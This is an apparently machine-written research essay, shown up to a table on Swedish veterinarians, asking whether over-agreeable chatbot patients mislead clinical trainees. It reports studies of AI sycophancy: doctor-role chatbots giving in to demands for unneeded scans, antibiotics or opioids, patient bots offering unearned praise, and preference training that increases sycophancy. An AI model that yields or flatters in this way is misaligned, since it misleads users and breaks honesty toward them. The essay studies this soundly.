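# Sycophancy in simulated patients: do agreeable chatbots distort clinical training?

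## Practice patients, chatbots and the complaint of too much agreement

Students of medicine, nursing and counselling learn to talk with patients partly by practising on people who play the part. A student may take a history from an actor with an invented cough, or tell a classmate that an imaginary scan looks bad, long before doing either on a ward. In the last few years, students have also begun to practise with chatbots instructed to act as patients. Research on these chatbots is new. For *Embracing the Future of Medical Education With Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patients*, Zeng, Qi and colleagues (2025) searched five databases up to June 2025 and found 28 studies, 26 of them from the previous two years.

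People who have tried these chatbots, and some who build them, often complain that the simulated patients are too nice. They take advice as soon as a student offers it, volunteer their secrets, forgive clumsiness and say thank you. If the complaint is right, students could misjudge how real patients behave and their own skill in handling them.

### Actors, classmates and chatbots

A simulated patient is a person, often an actor or a lay volunteer, trained to play a patient so that learners can practise. In exams, where every student should face the same performance, the person is called a standardized patient. Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues (2017), in *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*, describe a continuum between the two, from strict repetition when a grade depends on it to more freedom to respond to the individual learner when the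 purpose is teaching. People use the terms loosely, and Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues (2026), in *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice*, list nine names for people who do this kind of work.

Simulated patients also give feedback from the patient's perspective, such as whether they felt trust or understood the explanation. Much of the teaching happens earlier, through their reactions during the conversation, which Lovink, Groenier and colleagues (2024), in *How simulated patients contribute to student learning in an authentic way*, call feedback-in-action. A guarded answer, for example, shows the student immediately that the last question was poorly received. Lovink and colleagues' interviews with fifteen simulated patients at a Dutch university show that these reactions do not always follow the script. One player said a teacher had reproached them for being "too sweet"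 with a student. Another said they would help a struggling student recover when the role left some room for it. Human players can therefore be lenient too, which matters when comparing them with chatbots.

In peer role-play, one trainee plays the patient for another. It is inexpensive, and the student playing the patient learns what being a patient is like. Bosse, Nickel and colleagues (2015), in *Cost-effectiveness of peer role play and standardized patients in undergraduate communication training*, compared 34 medical students who practised on each other with 35 who practised on standardized patients. Peer role-play took 112 staff hours and standardized patients took 172. The extra 60 hours were the time the standardized patients spent in the training sessions. The peer group scored slightly higher in the exam afterwards (81.6% against 78.0%). In an earlier study, *Peer role-play and standardised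 patients in communication training* (2010), the same team found that students rated the realism of peers at 5.60 out of 6 and that of standardized patients at 5.53. Bosse and colleagues suggest using peers early in the degree and keeping standardized patients for exams and for scenes that are hard for classmates to play, such as breaking bad news.

A chatbot patient is a large language model (a program trained on text to produce replies) that has been instructed, mostly in ordinary prose, to play a patient. In *Virtual Patients Using Large Language Models*, Cook, Overgaard and colleagues (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT models a general prompt on how to be a patient and a one-page description of the case. Each time the clinician typed a line, the software sent the model the whole conversation so far, and the model wrote the next reply. Other systems speak aloud, including one that Emerson, Evanini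 and colleagues (2026) built at the US National Board of Medical Examiners and described in *Conversational AI for Virtual Standardized Patients using a Speech-to-Speech LLM*. Researchers usually call all of these "virtual patients", an older name that also covers programs with scripted, branching answers. Scripted programs can hardly be sycophantic, so evidence about them bears little on the complaint that chatbot patients agree too much.

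### Why schools turn to chatbots

Cost is the obvious reason to use chatbots as practice patients. Cook and colleagues paid about 51 US cents per conversation with the better of their two models, at 2024 prices. They compared this with a survey of older virtual patients, in which 85% of custom-built cases had cost more than $10,000 each.

*Web-Based AI-Driven Virtual Patient Simulator Versus Actor-Based Simulation* (Tyrrell, Sandhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison with actors. It reports a trial of both methods that enrolled 396 third-year students at two British medical schools. Excluding set-up costs, the chatbot session cost £33.48 per student and the actor session £61.75. More of the saving came from removing the tutor, who cost £200 per half-day, than from replacing the actor, who cost £115.

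Repetition may matter more than price. In the actor session, five or six students shared one actor for three hours. Each held one consultation of ten to fifteen minutes and watched the others. In the chatbot session, each student could meet three patients up to three times each, for up to nine conversations, at times they chose and with automatic feedback after every attempt. Few schools could offer this much practice with actors. *Evaluating Large Language Model–Based Automated Scoring* reports that students seldom get to practise again after feedback because staff time and the supply of standardized patients are limited. Elhilali, Ngo and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model–Based Patient Simulation to Foster Communication Skills*, add that no troupe of actors can cover the full social variety of patients, and they hope chatbots might.

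All of this gives schools good reason to want chatbot patients to work. It also means that students would encounter any flaw in the chatbots many times, often with no teacher present to notice it.

### What "too agreeable" means

Sycophancy is a language model's tendency to agree with, flatter or give way to the person it is talking to. *The Doctor Will Agree With You Now* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026) defines it more narrowly, as conforming to the user's beliefs at the expense of accuracy. This definition fits a simulated patient badly, because there is no correct answer for a frightened man to abandon when he decides whether to trust a nurse.

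The more useful term here is over-compliance, which means that a practice partner yields, discloses or calms down more readily than a comparable real patient would. Because this is a comparison, nobody can establish it from the chatbot's transcript alone. The term also leaves the cause open. The Dutch player who was "too sweet" may well have over-complied, and no language model was involved. A chatbot might over-comply because of sycophancy, which developers may train into models by rewarding replies that people like, or simply because its case description lists every symptom and doesn't instruct it to withhold any.

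In an invented example of the complaint, a nursing student talks to a chatbot playing Mr Hale, a 58-year-old who has stopped taking his blood-pressure tablets because they interfere with his sex life. He has told nobody, and he is cross after a ninety-minute wait. The student begins, "Your pressure's up again. You do know you have to take these every day?" Mr Hale replies, "You're right, I'm sorry. I stopped because they were causing trouble in the bedroom and I was too ashamed to say so. I was annoyed about the wait, but I feel better already. I'll start again tonight. Thank you for really listening."

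The student has not listened to anything yet. The reply contains four separate faults:

- Mr Hale accepts the advice too soon. Nobody has dealt with the side effect that made him stop, so he has no more reason to take the tablets than he had yesterday.
- He discloses without a good question. The student scolded him, and he handed over the one fact that a skilled interviewer might have needed ten minutes of tact to reach.
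- He calms down too quickly. His anger about the wait disappears before anyone has acknowledged it.
- He shows gratitude that the student has not earned, and so tells the student that a poor opening was a good one.

Cook and colleagues had three physicians each rate 60 conversations and mark whatever made the patient unrealistic. Across the 180 ratings, they marked the patient as overly agreeable in 31%, easily convinced in 19%, not offended or confused by poor clinical work in 18%, and too free with information in 16%. The 18% figure is probably too low a measure of the problem, because a physician deliberately played a weak student in only 16 of the 60 conversations, and most of the others gave the patient less bad work to object to.

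*State-Aware Virtual Patient Simulation for Training Psychiatrists in Challenging Clinical Scenarios* (2026) also lists oversharing among the most common problems in simulating patients with language models. In *Development and expert evaluation of a culturally adapted large language model*, a study of simulated consultations in Malay, experts objected that some patients gave clinically complete answers where a person would reveal information gradually. *Roleplay-doh* (2024), which presents a system that lets experienced counsellors correct a chatbot patient's behaviour, gives an example of unearned gratitude. A patient says they are failing a lot of people, and the helper responds with effusive praise. In the sample reply marked as undesirable, the patient thanks the helper, repeats the praise and ends by saying they feel "a lot better now". This example doesn't show how often the problem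 occurs.

The four are worth keeping separate because a chatbot can have one without the others. A simulated patient might argue about every tablet and still recite his whole sexual history on request, so designers who change how he argues may still need to change how readily he discloses information.

Real patients do all four things some of the time. Some are talkative, some are grateful for very little, and many agree to a prescription and never fill it. This polite agreement is a form of resistance, meaning a patient's reluctance to disclose, agree or change. Resistance can also show as argument, avoidance or withdrawal. In a single practice conversation, polite agreement looks exactly like over-compliance, because the conversation ends before anyone can see whether Mr Hale takes his tablets.

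Chatbot patients vary in how much they resist. Counsellors who tried the system in *Scaffolding Empathy* (2025) wanted more resistance and ambivalence, because the patients mostly came across as motivated and ready to change. But some of the novice counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) had the opposite experience. One described a patient stuck "in a loop", very politely refusing every suggestion. The physicians working with Cook also noted, in 59% of ratings, that the patient had improved the realism by stating a preference, challenging a recommendation or making a clear choice.

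Neither a simulated patient who always refuses nor one who is always grateful gives a contingent response, which is a reply that depends on the quality of what the trainee has just said. The trainee therefore can't tell from the reaction whether what they said was any good.

### Yielding as the patient and yielding as the doctor

Much of the alarming evidence about agreeable medical chatbots concerns chatbots playing the doctor rather than the patient. *SycoEval-EM* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models playing an emergency doctor would give in to a patient who demanded care that guidelines advise against: a CT scan for a low-risk headache, antibiotics for viral sinusitis, or opioids for ordinary acute back pain. A chatbot played the patient and pressed the demand for ten rounds with one of five tactics, such as appealing to fear or citing a supposed medical study.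 Nineteen models played the doctor in 75 encounters each, for a total of 1,425.

The share of encounters in which the doctor gave in ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-3-mini to 100% for Mistral Medium 3.1. Six models gave in more than half the time, and seven less than a tenth of the time. The models overall gave in most often to requests for scans (44% of encounters) and least often to requests for opioids (27%), while the choice of tactic made no detectable difference. Two physicians who read 95 of the conversations agreed almost perfectly with the automated verdicts. Peng and colleagues ran the tests in October 2025, when some of the models, such as GPT-3.5 Turbo, were already old. The ranking is out of date, but the wide variation between models is hard to dismiss.

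None of this establishes that chatbot *patients* yield too much, partly because patients have to be judged by a different standard. A doctor who orders a pointless scan has broken a guideline, and a reader can score that from the transcript. A patient who agrees to skip the scan may be responding sensibly to a good explanation, so whether the patient yielded too much depends on what the clinician said and what a comparable person would have done.

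For the experiment, Peng and colleagues told a chatbot patient to acknowledge refusals without accepting them and to keep escalating. The model they chose, Gemini 2.5 Flash, gave in 36% of the time when it played the doctor, so a model's record in one role is a poor guide to its behaviour in another under different instructions. This does not show that chatbot patients in general work well for training, since the behaviour of a patient told never to give way depends no more on what the trainee does than Mr Hale's. The same tendency to please the user may still lie behind yielding in both roles, but finding out would require testing the patients.

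### Three claims behind the worry

The worry about clinical training is really a chain of three claims, and evidence for one does little for the others.

The first claim in the chain is that chatbot patients yield more than real ones. Complaints from physicians and counsellors are informed and useful, but they rest on each rater's private sense of what a patient would do. A proper test would compare chatbot and real patients facing clinicians of similar skill, and count the four behaviours in each. Real conversations are hard to get, so *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), citing privacy, uses dialogues with simulated patients as its standard and acknowledges that they are an imperfect one. If actors are themselves softer than patients, a chatbot could match the actors and still be too easy. High ratings for realism don't settle the question either, because a chatbot can keep to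 its script and still yield too much. In *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, twenty medical students, not knowing which was which, rated a chatbot above human volunteers for keeping to the case script (4.32 against 4.08). Mr Hale also kept to his script, since every fact he gave away was in it.

Testing whether practice with a yielding partner changes what trainees learn requires an experiment that randomly assigns trainees to an easy or a resistant partner, then tests everyone's skill on the same new patient. Actors can play both parts, so the experiment need not involve chatbots. The results could favor either partner, since beginners may do better with a gentle start, and a patient who refuses everything may mainly discourage them.

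Self-efficacy, a trainee's own confidence in being able to do the task, is not adequate evidence, because an easy partner might raise confidence without improving skill. Yet it is what researchers mostly collect. *Artificial intelligence for affective-domain development in healthcare professions education* (Ismail and Zafira, 2026) reviewed 17 studies and found gains mainly in confidence, engagement, perceived skill and performance in simulations. Zeng and colleagues found that only 5 of 23 studies measured learning objectively. Samples are also often small. The 39 studies of history-taking reviewed in *Large Language Model–Based Virtual Patient Systems for History-Taking in Medical Education* (Li and Lebai Lutfi, 2026) typically had 10 to 50 students.

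The last claim is that the change reaches real care. Educators call it transfer when a skill learned in practice carries over to work with real patients. An exam with an actor cannot show transfer, because it is another simulation. Showing it requires following up some months later, with recordings of former trainees seeing their own patients or records of what those patients did afterwards. Bad habits from practice may fade quickly once a student is on the ward with a supervisor and patients who argue. Good habits can fade too. Bosse and colleagues warned that lasting change in clinical practice would generally take further training or continuous supervision, and their course provided neither.

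## Why an easy partner could mislead, and why chatbots are easy partners

Mr Hale's thanks could do harm because students practise in order to learn from the patient's reactions. Several long-established ideas about learning imply that students will learn slowly, or learn the wrong thing, from a patient who reacts warmly to everything. Most of these ideas come from experiments on memory, movement and music, so they may not apply to conversations with patients. Other ideas from the same research suggest that an easy partner helps, at least at the start.

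### What practice needs

People improve at a task partly by finding out how each attempt went. In the 1920s the psychologist Edward Thorndike had blindfolded volunteers repeatedly draw lines of a set length, and they got no better until someone told them which lines were right. Kluger and DeNisi (1996), in *The Effects of Feedback Interventions on Performance*, pooled 607 comparisons and found that feedback improved performance on average, with an effect size (d) of 0.41. This measure is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of scores, and 0.2 is small and 0.8 large. But feedback made performance worse in more than a third of the comparisons. It worked less well when it drew attention away from the task and toward the person, as praise tends to do. Mr Hale's "thank you for really listening" is praise, and he would probably have offered it whatever the student said.

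Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) studied violinists and pianists in *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance*. They described deliberate practice as working repeatedly on a particular weakness, with immediate feedback and tasks just beyond what one can comfortably do. A patient who accepts everything never exposes the weakness, so the student has nothing to work on. The theory has weaker support in the professions than in music. *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald, 2014) pooled the evidence and found that hours of practice accounted for 21% of the differences in performance between musicians and less than 1% of those between professionals. Ericsson objected that many of the hours they counted were not deliberate practice.

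The psychologist Robert Bjork used the term "desirable difficulties" for conditions that slow people down during practice but help them later. In an experiment by Shea and Morgan (1979), volunteers learned three patterns of arm movement. Those who practised one pattern at a time were faster during practice, but those who practised them in mixed order did better when tested ten days later. Good performance in a practice session can therefore be a poor sign of learning. Bjork's term only covers difficulties that the learner can overcome with effort, so a patient who shuts down at the first word may be too difficult to learn from.

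Easy practice can also spoil calibration, the match between how well people expect to do and how well they actually do. Simon and Bjork (2001), in *Metacognition in Motor Learning*, found that people who had practised one movement at a time overestimated how well they would do on a later test. Something similar happens when developers test customer-service chatbots on simulated customers. Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 tasks, with the same chatbot serving them. The simulated customers gave all their details early and tended to change course quietly when the chatbot made a mistake, whereas people pushed back. The chatbot succeeded more often with the simulated customers than with people. The simulated customers also rated it too generously, with GPT-5.1's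 overall ratings too high by 18% of the scale. A student who judged their own skill by practice with such a partner would likewise overestimate it.

Finally, practice carries over best when it resembles the eventual task. In *Levels of Processing Versus Transfer Appropriate Processing*, Morris, Bransford and Franks (1977) found that people who studied words by thinking about rhymes did better on a rhyming test than people who thought about meaning, though thinking about meaning usually helps memory more. With an agreeable patient who never takes offence, a student practises explaining and being thanked, but cannot practise repairing a conversation that has gone wrong. Psychotherapists call such moments ruptures. *Can LLMs identify and repair ruptures?* (Lee, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) lists avoidance, open complaint and compliance without agreement among their forms. Clients whose therapists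 repair ruptures successfully tend to do better and drop out less.

Among studies of language models, the closest to an experiment on unrealistic partners used programs as the learners. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small AI assistant by having each talk with a different simulated user, and kept everything else the same. One simulated user was an ordinary chatbot told to play a person. Chatbots in this role tend to be too cooperative and tidy. Another was a model trained further on messages real people sent to chatbots. The assistant that practised with the role-playing chatbot earned higher scores with that partner, but when 283 people compared it with the untrained version, they preferred it only 51% of the time. The assistant that practised with the more human partner won 58%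 of its comparisons with the untrained version.

This fits the worry well, but it is weak evidence about students. The assistants learned by adjusting to a numerical score and could not ask a supervisor whether their partner was realistic. The two partners also differed in variety and wording as well as cooperativeness. Experiments with human trainees, such as the workshop trial on responding to resistance, provide much more direct evidence.

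### The case for an easy start

A beginning nursing student meeting Mr Hale has to remember which tablets affect sexual function, phrase an open question, watch the time and avoid sounding like a parent, all at once. John Sweller's cognitive load theory holds that people can handle only a few new things at a time, and that a task demanding more leaves no capacity for learning. On this view, Mr Hale should not be bad-tempered until the student can ask open questions easily. Later research in the same tradition found that support which helps beginners can hold back more experienced learners. This suggests that the right difficulty changes as the student improves.

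Anxiety is another reason an easy partner may help. A student who freezes in front of an angry actor and five classmates may learn mainly to dread the next session. The psychologist Albert Bandura argued that success is the strongest source of self-efficacy, and that failure does the most damage before a person has had any successes. A chatbot that is pleasant to talk to may also get far more use, and ten mediocre conversations a week could plausibly teach more than one excellent conversation a term.

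Practice that starts easy can also get harder. Teachers routinely simplify a task and then withdraw the help in steps, and a school could do the same with simulated patients, starting with a talkative one, then a guarded one, then one who already distrusts the clinic. Many real patients are friendly, so a student who had practised only with hostile ones might expect too much conflict on the ward.

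I find most of this persuasive as a case for easy patients whom a teacher has chosen and will later replace. It is less persuasive as a defence of chatbots that are easy by accident, because nobody has planned the next step and a student may not realise there is one. Bandura himself warned that people who have had only easy successes come to expect quick results and get discouraged when they fail. "Easy" can also mean either that a patient has a simple problem but still reacts to what the student says, or that the patient barely reacts to it.

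### A worked example

A calculation with invented numbers makes the difference clearer. Suppose a student tries two ways of recommending a treatment. The good approach begins by asking what worries the patient, and the poor one begins with a lecture. A real patient accepts the advice 50% of the time after the good approach and 10% after the poor one. For an agreeable patient, the rates are 90% and 80%. How many tries would the student need to tell from the patients' answers that one approach works better?

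Statisticians have a standard approximation for this:

n = 7.84 × [p1(1−p1) + p2(1−p2)] / (p1−p2)²

Here n is the number of tries needed with each approach, and p1 and p2 are the two acceptance rates. The top of the fraction measures chance variation, which is greatest when a patient is as likely to say yes as no. The bottom is the square of the gap between the two rates, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the number of tries. The 7.84, which is (1.96 + 0.84)², sets the standard of proof. The 1.96 corresponds to 5% significance, which means that if the approaches were equally good, chance would produce an apparent difference only one time in twenty. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, which means that if the difference is real, the student would detect it four times out of five.

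For the real patient, the top is 0.25 + 0.09 = 0.34 and the bottom is 0.4² = 0.16, which gives 16.7, or 17 tries of each approach. For the agreeable patient, the top is 0.09 + 0.16 = 0.25 and the bottom is only 0.1² = 0.01, which gives 196. The same formula works for other invented patients:

| Patient | Accepts after good approach | Accepts after poor approach | Tries of each needed | Average acceptance |
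|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 50% | 10% | 17 | 30% |
| Agreeable | 90% | 80% | 196 | 85% |
| Generous but responsive | 90% | 50% | 17 | 70% |
| Stubborn | 15% | 5% | 138 | 10% |
| Always refuses | 0% | 0% | No number is enough | 0% |

The generous patient says yes more than twice as often as the real one but is just as informative, because the quality of the student's approach makes the same difference to the answer. The stubborn patient is nearly as uninformative as the agreeable one. If a patient always refuses, the approach makes no difference, and the student could practice forever without learning which approach is better. To tell good work from bad, students need a patient whose answers depend on the quality of their approach, and how nice the patient is on average matters much less.

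A simulated patient that is too agreeable on average could still give students the wrong expectations, even if it teaches them the right technique. A student who uses both approaches equally often will see the generous patient accept 70% of the time, and may be dismayed when real patients accept 30%.

Real students don't run significance tests, and they learn from a patient's tone and questions as well as from a final yes or no. A supervisor can also tell them that the lecture was a bad idea. The 17 and the 196 are therefore useful for comparing how much information the two patients' answers carry, not for predicting how long anyone needs to practise.

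### Training on approval

The best-studied explanation for agreeable chatbots is that developers train them to give replies people prefer, commonly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). After a language model has learned to continue text, people compare pairs of its replies. A second program, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which reply people will prefer. Developers then train the chatbot to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

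Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this procedure makes a chatbot more likely to endorse a user's false belief. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each possible reply by a weight, e^(βr), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the reply's score and β is how strongly training favours high-scoring replies. Agreement becomes more common whenever agreeing replies have a higher average weight than correcting ones. Even a small preference in the scores can make agreement much more common. Using invented numbers, suppose a model agrees half the time and every agreeing reply scores one point higher than every correcting one. Agreement rises to 73% with β at 1, and to 88% with β at 2.

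They tested how often real reward models have such a preference by using them to score 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each question in a set where the user had made a mistake. The agreeing replies scored higher on about 30–40% of the questions. They then had a chatbot generate many replies and keep the highest-scoring one, which made it more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the others. Training on approval can evidently increase or reduce sycophancy.

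In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) examined three large collections of human choices between replies and found only a slight preference for agreement. People chose the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third. Much of this margin came from cases where the user was right and agreement was appropriate. The researchers did not train any models on these choices, so they could not say how far training would magnify the preference.

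In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) trained models and found that data with no visible flattery can make them more sycophantic. They measured how often a model dropped a correct answer when the user objected. For OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish each stage of its training, the rate rose from 12% to 32% after the stage that used pairs of preferred and rejected replies. In much of the data, a large model had written all the preferred replies and a small one all the rejected replies, and the large model was 22.5 times as sycophantic as the small one. Training on those pairs alone produced a rate of 35%, and swapping the labels to prefer the small model's replies cut it to 0.6%. Hardly any of the conversations showed a user correcting a fact, and none showed the model giving in to one.

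That is strong evidence of cause and effect, at least for one kind of sycophancy in fairly small models. There is also some evidence that AI graders, which developers increasingly use in place of people, can add to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a model write marking schemes for pleasant-sounding values, and the scheme for "social harmony" rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Across 20 values chosen as likely to encourage sycophancy, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9% of the time when trained on schemes that promoted the value, and 36.9% when trained on schemes that promoted its opposite. Among values picked at random, some raised the rate and others lowered it.

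These experiments all tested the chatbot as an assistant, and mostly tested whether it would accept something false. It is still conjecture that the same training makes it give way when it plays Mr Hale. A direct test would have the same model play him before and after preference training, with the same good and bad openings each time.

### The assistant behind the role

A related explanation is that the chatbot never quite stops being a helpful assistant. Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025), in *Flipping the Dialogue*, tested this with chatbots told to play the person asking for help. The simulated user asked a multiple-choice question, the assistant said it wasn't sure and asked the user for the answer, and the researchers checked whether the simulated user supplied it. GPT-4o stayed in the user's role in only 39% of 2,000 tests, and the smaller GPT-4o mini in 80%. A model trained on real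 users' messages did so in 94%. The equivalent mistake for a simulated patient would be to explain its own treatment plan to the nurse.

The chatbots were also easier to distract. When the assistant proposed talking about something else, GPT-4o stuck to its original request 71% of the time, compared with 95% for the model trained on users' messages. Naous and colleagues suggest sycophancy as the reason, but they did not test this. They also found that models trained to play the user matched real users' language better when they started from a plain text-predictor than from a finished assistant, which supports the idea that the assistant's habits are hard to remove. The chatbots in these tests are now old.

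Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, looked for the assistant's habits inside a model. They had the model reflect on the same conversations once as the user and once as the assistant, then subtracted its internal activity as the assistant from its internal activity as the user. This gave them a direction that corresponds to "being the user". It pointed only modestly away from traits such as accommodating and cooperative, and slightly towards a few others, including deferential.

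Pushing the model along this direction made its messages shorter and more casual, and raised the share of conversations it predicted users would abandon from 48% to 67%. But it was hardly any better at predicting when they would leave. A strong push also made a simulated maths student express doubt in 57% of messages, against 34% for real students. So the role has some causal effect on behaviour, but strengthening it is more likely to produce a caricature than a well-timed reaction. Most of this work used a single fairly small model, and it does not show where the assistant's habits came from.

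In *Roleplay-doh*, some counsellors described their patient as "reluctant" or "not talkative" in the instructions but got a forthcoming one. The designers also found in early testing that the model was less likely to slip into the assistant's voice when asked to write the patient's next line than when told to be the patient. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* makes a similar distinction.

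That 2026 study concerns AI agents whose assigned character was no longer in their top-level instructions but still appeared in the conversation. The model could still represent the character without speaking as that character.

### Too few refusals to learn from

Perhaps chatbots play difficult patients badly because their training data contains so few of them. Transcripts of real therapy are hard to get, and hardly any show a patient quietly deciding not to come back. The success of models trained on real users' messages suggests that better examples help. So does the success of ResistClient, a simulated counselling client that *Beyond Compliance* (2026) trained on varied examples of resistance. But good examples can improve a model whatever caused the original fault, so neither result shows that a shortage of examples caused it.

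Chatbots also appear to play fictional villains less faithfully than heroes. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) had leading chatbots play 800 characters, 200 at each of four moral levels, and used language models to score how faithful the portrayals were. The average score fell from 3.21 for heroes to 3.14 for flawed but good characters, 2.71 for selfish ones and 2.62 for villains. Asking the model to reason first did not solve the problem. Chatbots often replaced subtle malice with plain aggression, so a designer who asks for a "resistant" patient may get an openly aggressive one.

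Yi and colleagues attribute the decline to safety training, which discourages deceit and manipulation, but this is an inference because they did not compare models with and without that training. A shortage of examples to learn from doesn't neatly explain the pattern either. Villains made up only 2.6% of the character portrayals in their source collection, but selfish characters made up 27.5%, slightly more than heroes, and the biggest drop in quality came with the selfish ones. If the chatbots' training data resembled that collection, they had plenty of selfish characters to imitate. A wary patient may only be putting his own interests ahead of the student's comfort, but that seems to be roughly where the chatbots begin to struggle.

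### Drift in long conversations

A chatbot may also start out resistant and soften. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, had four recent models play students with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), each chatting to a friend about school for 28 turns. The same four models also rated how strongly the symptoms showed, on a scale from 0 to 54. Without reminders of the character being played, the average rating fell from 27.5 near the start to 7.6 at the end. Reminders slowed the decline, so the change of subject during the chat cannot fully explain it.

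The cause is less certain. One hypothesis is that the original instructions influence the model less as the conversation gets longer. Leins and colleagues suggest that sycophancy may add to the effect by pushing the model towards more socially expected behaviour, but their experiment did not separate the two explanations. It also did not include patients, or a partner who tried to persuade the character of anything. But Jeong and colleagues found that activity along their "user" direction weakened as conversations went on, as one would expect if the model were gradually returning to its assistant persona.

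*The Assistant Axis* (2026), however, found that a model that began as the assistant drifted away from that character in 100 simulated conversations about a user's emotional problems, but not in conversations about coding. The model was playing the helper, so the result does not apply directly to a chatbot patient. But it suggests that emotional conversations can themselves cause drift, and that a simulated patient who softens after twenty minutes may have lost his character without turning back into the assistant.

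## Comparisons of role-played and real patients

Teachers had reason to worry about easy practice partners long before chatbots, because actors and classmates may also be easier to deal with than the patients they play. Several research teams have compared role-played and real patients. Most of the data come from motivational interviewing, a counselling method that draws out a person's own reasons for change instead of arguing for it. A nurse using it with Mr Hale would ask what he dislikes about the tablets and what worries him about going without them, hoping he would make the case for treatment himself.

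Trainers in this field often check a clinician's work by recording a session and having raters score it for adherence (how far the clinician used the method's techniques) and competence (how well the clinician used them). Recording real clients requires their consent, and some clients are much harder to talk to than others, so trainers often record the clinician with someone playing a client instead. This is a fair substitute only if clinicians who do well with the pretend client also do well with real ones.

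### How well the scores match

Decker, Carroll and colleagues (2012), in *Correspondence of Motivational Interviewing Adherence and Competence Ratings*, compared scores from role-played and real sessions for 91 clinicians trained in motivational interviewing, and found a poor match. The correlations ranged from 0.05 to 0.27, where 0 means that one score doesn't help predict the other and 1 means that it predicts it perfectly. Even at 0.27, one score accounts for only about 7% (0.27 squared) of the differences in the other. Clinicians also often met the required standard in one kind of session but not the other.

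The low correlation means that a clinician's score with a role-played client was a poor guide to how they compared with their colleagues when the client was real. It does not show which kind of client was easier, because adding one point to every clinician's score with role-played clients would leave the correlation unchanged.

Zac Imel and colleagues found a closer match in 2014, when they compared therapists' sessions with standardized patients and with real ones. The correlations between scores in the two kinds of session averaged 0.4 and ranged from 0.04 to 0.75. A therapist's scores also varied much less across standardized patients than across real ones, as one would expect when actors give the same performance each time.

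Some of the mismatch in both studies probably comes from judging people on very few conversations. In an earlier study of therapists treating addiction, Imel, Baer and Martino found that ratings varied about as much among one therapist's clients as they did between therapists. If this is generally true, and differences between therapists make up half of the variation in single-session scores, two sessions by the same therapist with different real clients would correlate at only 0.5. If a role-played session is equally noisy, 0.5 is also the highest correlation to expect between a role-played session and a real one, even if therapists behave the same way in both. A perfectly repeatable role-play would raise this maximum to about 0.71, the square root of 0.5.

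Against a ceiling of 0.5, the 2014 average of 0.4 looks quite good. The highest figure Decker and colleagues found is still only about half the ceiling, so noise can explain some of their poor result, but probably not all of it.

### What the client contributes to the score

The earlier study by Imel and colleagues is more relevant to easy partners, because therapists' scores in it partly reflected the client. The client's motivation at the beginning of the session predicted the therapist's score, as did the number of days on which the client used drugs or alcohol during treatment. The severity of the client's addiction at the start of treatment did not consistently predict the score.

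A role-play partner who starts out willing to change can raise a therapist's score even if the therapist's skill has not changed, because raters give credit for drawing out reasons to change and reflecting them back. A client who arrives saying that his drinking frightens his daughter has already supplied a reason, so the therapist only has to reflect it. With a client who was sent by a court and insists that nothing is wrong, the same therapist must first find a way to raise the subject of change, and may start arguing.

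The effect may not always run in that direction. A reluctant client gives a skilled therapist more chances to show how to handle reluctance, so an easy partner might make a beginner look more skilled than they are and hide what an expert can do. A client's motivation may also be a result of good therapy rather than a cause of it. For example, a client may arrive at the third session motivated because the first two went well. Imel and colleagues recommended that future analyses consider how therapist and client influence each other.

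A high mark with a chatbot patient is hard to interpret because it could reflect the student's skill or the patient's agreeableness. Giving every student the same patient makes comparisons between students fairer, but it doesn't make the mark a good estimate of how any of them would do with a less cooperative patient.

### Veterinarians on the telephone and on the farm

The most detailed comparison, *Clinician motivational interviewing skills in ‘simulated’ and ‘real-life’ consultations differ* (Bard, Forsberg and colleagues, 2023), studied 36 Swedish veterinarians who advise dairy farmers on preventing disease in their herds. The researchers randomly chose half of them to record their consultations before a six-workshop course in motivational interviewing, and half afterwards. Together, they recorded 106 telephone consultations with actors and 170 visits to their own clients' farms.

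The actors played farm staff with one of three problems: a digestive disorder, poor udder health or calves with diarrhoea. They had a background description but no script. The researchers told them to start out ambivalent about change and then respond genuinely to what the veterinarian said. Professional raters scored the recordings without knowing who was speaking, though they could presumably tell a telephone call from a farm visit.

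The veterinarians used the method considerably better with the actors on the broad ratings, but the counts of particular behaviours were more mixed:

| Measure | With actors | With real clients |
|---|---|---|
| Drawing out reasons for change (1–5) | 2.63 | 1.58 |
| Partnership (1–5) | 3.12 | 2.05 |
| Empathy (1–5) | 2.95 | 2.27 |
| Invitations to collaborate | 2.82 | 0.62 |
| Persuasion after asking permission | 3.37 | 0.99 |
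| Questions | 9.84 | 15.46 |
| Giving information | 12.45 | 17.1 |
| Simple reflections of what the client said | 2.53 | 5.61 |
| Affirmations | 1.77 | 2.52 |

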